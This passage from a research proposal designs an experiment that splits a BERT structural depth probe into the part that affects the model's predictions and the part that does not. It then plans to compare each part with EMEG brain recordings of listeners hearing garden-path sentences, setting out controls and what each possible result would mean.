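| Lyu and colleagues | Depths from a structural probe | None | EMEG |

Pinier and colleagues combined interventions with EEG, but their task involved no grammar. The last two rows of the table complement each other. An experiment combining them would need no new recordings because the EMEG data are public.

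### Splitting the depth estimate in two

The experiment would start from the depth probe that Lyu and colleagues used and find out which part of it affects BERT's predictions. The geometry of the probe makes this easy to set up. The estimated depth of a word is the squared length of the vector Bh, and rotating the axes of a space doesn't change any lengths. Researchers can therefore choose axes that separate the directions that affect BERT's prediction from those that don't:

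```
estimated depth = ‖used part of Bh‖² + ‖unused part of Bh‖²
```

Every word then has two numbers that add up to its original depth.

Finding the right axes requires unambiguous sentences. "The woman drove to the park" and "The woman driven to the park" differ in one word, and the two verb forms mean almost the same, but "drove" has depth 0 and "driven" has depth 2. Researchers would add a blank at the end of each sentence and measure how BERT divides its probability between "was" and a full stop. They would then copy part of BERT's state for "driven" into its state for "drove" at one of layers 12 to 16, and run the later layers on the result.

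Suppose Bh has only two numbers:

| State at "drove" | Bh | Estimated depth | Probability of "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| First number copied from "driven" | (1.2, 0.3) | 1.53 | 0.60 |
| Second number copied from "driven" | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Both copied | (1.2, 0.7) | 1.93 | 0.60 |

Both numbers contribute to the estimated depth, but BERT uses only the first. In a real probe with dozens of dimensions, the directions BERT uses probably wouldn't line up with single numbers, so researchers would have to search for them. Distributed alignment search is designed for this, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies it to syntax. The method learns which directions to copy from one sentence to another so that the prediction changes accordingly, and leaves everything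 at right angles to them unchanged. Here researchers would restrict the search to the probe's subspace.

Several precautions matter:

- The search should aim to reproduce the effect of copying the whole state, because a search for the largest effect tends to find artificial directions.
- After finding the used part, researchers should search the remainder again, and repeat this until copying what is left no longer changes the prediction in new sentences. Otherwise the "unused" part might contain a second copy of the same information.
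- The split has to work on "The dog found in the park" as well. "Driven" differs from "drove" in form, and BERT might respond to the form alone, but "found" looks the same on both readings.
- BERT reads in both directions, so adding a blank may change the state of "found". The depths for the brain comparison should come from fragments that include the blank.
- Researchers should fix the split before they look at any brain data.

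### Comparing each part with the EMEG recordings

Each of the 120 garden-path sentences would have a used depth and an unused depth for its first verb, and each set of depths would give an RDM. The listener knows only "The dog found in the park" until "was" becomes recognisable, so the best time for the comparison is the start of the main-verb epoch, before the uniqueness point.

This window is short, and the verb's whole depth might not match brain activity there. If it doesn't, researchers could apply the same split to the depths after "The dog found in" and use the preposition epoch, where Lyu and colleagues found a match with the full depth vector.

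For each listener, researchers would subtract the unused part's rho from the used part's rho, then test whether the average across listeners is above or below zero.

The used and unused parts may differ in ways unrelated to use. If the used part has 3 directions and the unused part has 61, one may vary much more across sentences and so be easier to detect in noisy recordings. Researchers should therefore split the probe's subspace at random thousands of times, keep only the splits whose parts have the same number of directions as the real parts and similar variation, and check whether the real difference is unusual compared with the differences from those splits. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses a similar control for interventions, switching off an equal number of randomly chosen features.

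An untrained BERT-large with its own depth probe would show how much of the match comes from the identity and order of the words. Its predictions are meaningless, so only its whole depth is of interest. A parser with information about how nouns and verbs behave but no hidden states would show whether the match requires a language model.

Researchers select the used part for its effect on the probability of "was", so it will probably vary with how strongly BERT expects "was". A match with the brain could then reflect the listeners' expectations. Controlling for BERT's probability of "was" could remove this influence, but, like a control for surprisal, it could also remove some of the real effect. Researchers should therefore report the result with and without the control.

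Any test that shuffles the data should shuffle sentences, not the 7,140 pairs. The choice of unit made a large difference in a second experiment by Rahbar, which compared 272 pairs formed from 17 languages. One apparent effect had a p-value of 0.0006 when Rahbar treated the pairs as independent, but 0.155 when the languages were the unit.

### What each result would mean

If copying all of Bh from "driven" to "drove" doesn't change BERT's prediction, BERT doesn't use the depth that this probe recovers, at least in that layer and for these sentences. Any match with the brain would then involve information that BERT doesn't use. A probe trained with dropout would help to check whether the first probe missed another copy of the depth that BERT does use.

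If copying does change the prediction, the brain comparison could turn out in several ways:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The used part matches better than the unused part and than random splits | The depth information that BERT relies on is closer to what listeners represent, so a match is some guide to use |
| The unused part matches better | A match is a misleading guide to use |
| Both match about equally well | A match says little about use |
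| Neither matches, but the whole depth does | The match needs both parts, or the recordings are too noisy to separate them |
| The used part matches, but the parser's depths match just as well | BERT and listeners share a reading that word statistics can also supply |
| The used part matches, but the untrained network's depths match just as well | Word identity and order may be enough to explain the match |

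The copying experiment would already have settled whether BERT uses depth, so none of these results would make the EMEG recordings evidence of that. The recordings would show whether the parts of a representation that BERT uses are more likely to match the brain than the parts it doesn't. We need to know this before treating a match as a sign of use in a network where nobody has intervened.

The third and fourth results would be hard to interpret without knowing how small a difference the experiment could detect. Only 16 listeners took part, and they heard each sentence once. The difference between the two parts is also likely to be smaller than the match itself. Abdou and colleagues tried RSA on their fMRI data but set it aside because the alternatives to decoding that they tested were less powerful or less consistent. Before running the comparison, researchers could add to the recordings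 an artificial signal that follows only the used part, and find out how strong it has to be for the analysis to detect it.

A clear result for BERT and one kind of garden-path sentence would still be a single case. Testing other constructions and networks would add more than repeating the experiment in other layers, which would add little because neighbouring layers give similar depths. A left-to-right model would need a different probe that recovers the verb's depth from the states of later words.
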